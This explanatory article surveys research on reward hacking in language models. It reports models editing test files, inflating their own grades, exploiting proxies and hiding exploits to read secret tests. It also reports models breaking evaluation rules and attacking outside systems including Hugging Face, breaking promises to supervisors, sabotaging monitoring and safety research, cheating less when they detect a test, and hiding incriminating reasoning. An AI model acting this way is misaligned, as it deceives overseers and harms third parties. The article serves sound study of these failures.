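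Some of these failures may occur because the models don't know the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. They stress that this is still well below the 48.4 that the Thinking model reached without being told, but the instruction closed more than half the gap between the two models. The Thinking model also got a misleadingly good score in a world that tests whether agents avoid an off switch, because it mistook the switch for an item to collect and walked into it.

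The researchers also used GRPO to train four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Before training, the models did poorly on both measures. After training, the largest one earned an observed reward of about 40 in Absent Supervisor but a hidden score of about 25. In Boat Race, the two largest models learned the back-and-forth trick, which earned them an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden score near 0.

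Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, because the models settled on a quick way to earn reward before they had tried anything else. They tried giving credit for individual steps, encouraging exploration in the prompt, showing the models more of their own history and rewarding randomness, but none of these solved the problem.

Their results suggest a simpler explanation. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more of the reward used in training, so better exploration would not lead a model away from it. In Boat Race, the Thinking model earned an observed reward of about 24 for laps, hardly more than the 22 for going back and forth, so a model that discovered laps would have had little reason to switch. These experiments show that a poor proxy produces poor behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that poor exploration causes it.

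Outside these toy worlds, the most common proxies are benchmark scores and unit tests. Rogero reports that in June 2026 the software company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR found that a model hacked a task in 80% of attempts. The rate stayed at 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat" and rose to 95% when it asked the model to use only methods the designer intended.

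Proxy exploitation is by far the best-established of these behaviours, since evaluators using different methods keep finding it in models from several companies. It also occurs in ordinary use. The research group Transluce looked for coding agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and found severe cases in nearly 2% of sessions in one collection of real conversations.

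### Tampering with the measurement

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, by David Africa and Hans Ethan Ting, starts with a proof about when tampering pays. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. One action, $a_w$, always produces an observed reward of 1, and the agent can take it in any state. Every honest action earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, which is below 1. Since the agent can tamper at every later step whatever it does now, its best possible future is the same either way, and only the present step makes a difference:

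$$Q^*(s,a_w) - Q^*(s,a) \ge 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0$$

Here $Q^*$ is the total discounted reward an agent gets by taking an action and then acting optimally. If honest work earns at most 0.8, tampering is worth at least 0.2 more, however much the agent discounts the future. The proof doesn't cover an agent whose operators might notice and take the tampering action away.

Africa and Ting then tested whether real models would learn to tamper. They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do single-digit arithmetic, judge whether film reviews were positive, and summarize news stories in one sentence. In two of the three conditions, the model graded its own answer from 0 to 1.

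| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What determines the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside score |
| Honest | Yes | An outside score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade models received the same grading prompt, so any difference between them must come from using the grade as the reward. Each run lasted 500 rounds. The training method had no critic and compared each reward with a running average of recent ones.

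The effect was largest for summaries. In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, meaning the average grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 for summaries in the Selfgrade condition but about 0.20 for film reviews. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right.

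Models in the Honest condition also overrated their summaries, by about 0.55, although they gained nothing by it. The link to reward therefore accounts for only about 0.37 of the 0.92 inflation. Some of the rest may come from the measure of accuracy, which counts words shared with a reference summary and can give a low score to a good summary that uses different words. In the other two tasks, inflation in the Honest condition was close to zero or negative.

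This is good evidence that a model will learn to inflate a measurement it controls. But the experimenters asked for the grade and connected it to the reward, much as Olds wired the electrode to a lever. The models were also small, and raising a number is about the simplest form of tampering.

Højmark and colleagues describe how Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two other models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks and rewarded any solution that passed the unit tests. Both models learned by themselves to edit the test files. This is tampering by any of the definitions discussed earlier, although the models had access to the files and nobody checked how the solutions passed.

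Reports on released models often group tampering with other kinds of cheating. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR found that the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. Reading secret tests doesn't change the measurement, so this is closer to exploiting a proxy than to tampering.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar mixture when it gave models hacking exercises with rules about which systems they could attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined sometimes broke the rules. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others probed the evaluation software for the answer. In one exercise that a setup error had made impossible, the model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a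 security alert.

In July 2026, OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models had already spent more than two months exploiting one of the company's internal systems without its knowledge. These incidents leave little doubt that current models can interfere with the systems around a test. They don't show that the models wanted a higher reward, since a model trying to complete its task might do the same.

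### Does a small hack lead to a larger one?

Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic raised this possibility in a 2024 study. According to Metoyer's summary, language models trained on tasks with loopholes sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward. Such a model does not need to stumble on each new way to raise its reward separately, as the Q-learner did.

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found still broader effects in models that learned to reward hack during production training. Rogero reports that other bad behaviour also became much more common, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the problem from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the model only in conversation could have thought it was fixed.

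MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success with inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. Researchers don't fully understand why this helps, but one possible explanation follows from Turner's argument about pizza. If reward strengthens the thoughts that led to an action, rewarding a model for hacking without permission would also train it to ignore instructions. Giving permission would avoid this, because the model would then be following instructions when it hacks. Højmark and colleagues caution that inoculation only partly solves the problem.

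*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on examples of fairly harmless hacks also hacked in situations where this meant causing serious harm and evading oversight. The effect varies between models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Reinforcement learning on these problems produced less hacking than the researchers expected, and they suspect this was because they used Qwen 3 models. When models learned from examples instead, the GPT-OSS models carried hacking over to new coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 did.

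Taken together, these studies make generalisation from small hacks a real risk, but not one whose size anybody can predict for a new model.

### Following the grader when it changes its mind

The Q-learner kept pressing its old button after the wire had moved. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether language models change their behavior when they come to believe that something else earns reward.

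They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader prefers a certain coding style and users prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If $R$ is the share of a copy's programs that use the style, the gap is

$$R(\text{grader for, users against}) - R(\text{grader against, users for})$$

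A positive gap means the model favors the grader. The documents had to give the grader a preference that conflicted with someone else's, because models in earlier trials tended to treat everyone as having the same preference. In other versions, the grader's preference conflicted with that of OpenAI's leadership or with an invented European law.

To check the method, the researchers built three models, each favouring a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests the model built to favour users leaned slightly towards the grader.

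They then applied the method to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its choices between the other authorities changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests but smaller and less certain on the other two.

Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

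| Stage of training | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

At the late stage, the model already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed little. But documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped the lying, even though they also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

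The two models that Redwood Research trained to hack also followed the grader more than their original versions did. For one coding style, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the hacks these models had learned, so the models seem to have learned something more general than how to edit test files.

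Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic also found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found an internal representation of the grader. When they weakened the representation's influence, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

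This is fairly strong evidence that some models represent their graders and act on what they believe the graders reward, but much weaker evidence that they want reward for its own sake. A model might please the grader to avoid being retrained, and the test can't distinguish this from wanting approval for its own sake. Following a grader's preferences also doesn't imply any interest in seizing the reward signal, for the same reason that Byrnes's agent might want the red button pressed but leave the wires alone.

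The evidence of an increase also comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times to get reliable results. If they found nothing in a new model, they could not tell whether the model was indifferent to the grader or the documents had failed to change its beliefs.

### Newer models that cheat less in tests

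OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave models difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But it also reports that Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which makes any remaining misbehaviour harder to detect.

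In December the security company Gray Swan published tests of many companies' models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in which an agent could take a harmful shortcut. In one, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked its reward 0.8% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. According to the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), in *OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each did so 4.1% of the time.

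Measured rates of reward hacking vary widely between tests. On the benchmark in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 somewhat older models. Studies also disagree about whether more capable models hack more. AISI found no clear trend and suggests that the details of training matter more than capability.

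A model may also cheat less because it recognises that it is being tested. peralice took a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat and added one line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

These are tentative results from a few days' work, and a model might reasonably take the extra line as a hint about what the user wants. But they fit the pattern in Højmark's experiments, where honesty depended on what the grader seemed to reward. peralice also gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task that was not designed to tempt it into cheating, though its scoring had a known weakness. The model moved work outside the part of the program that the test measured and tuned its code to the test cases.
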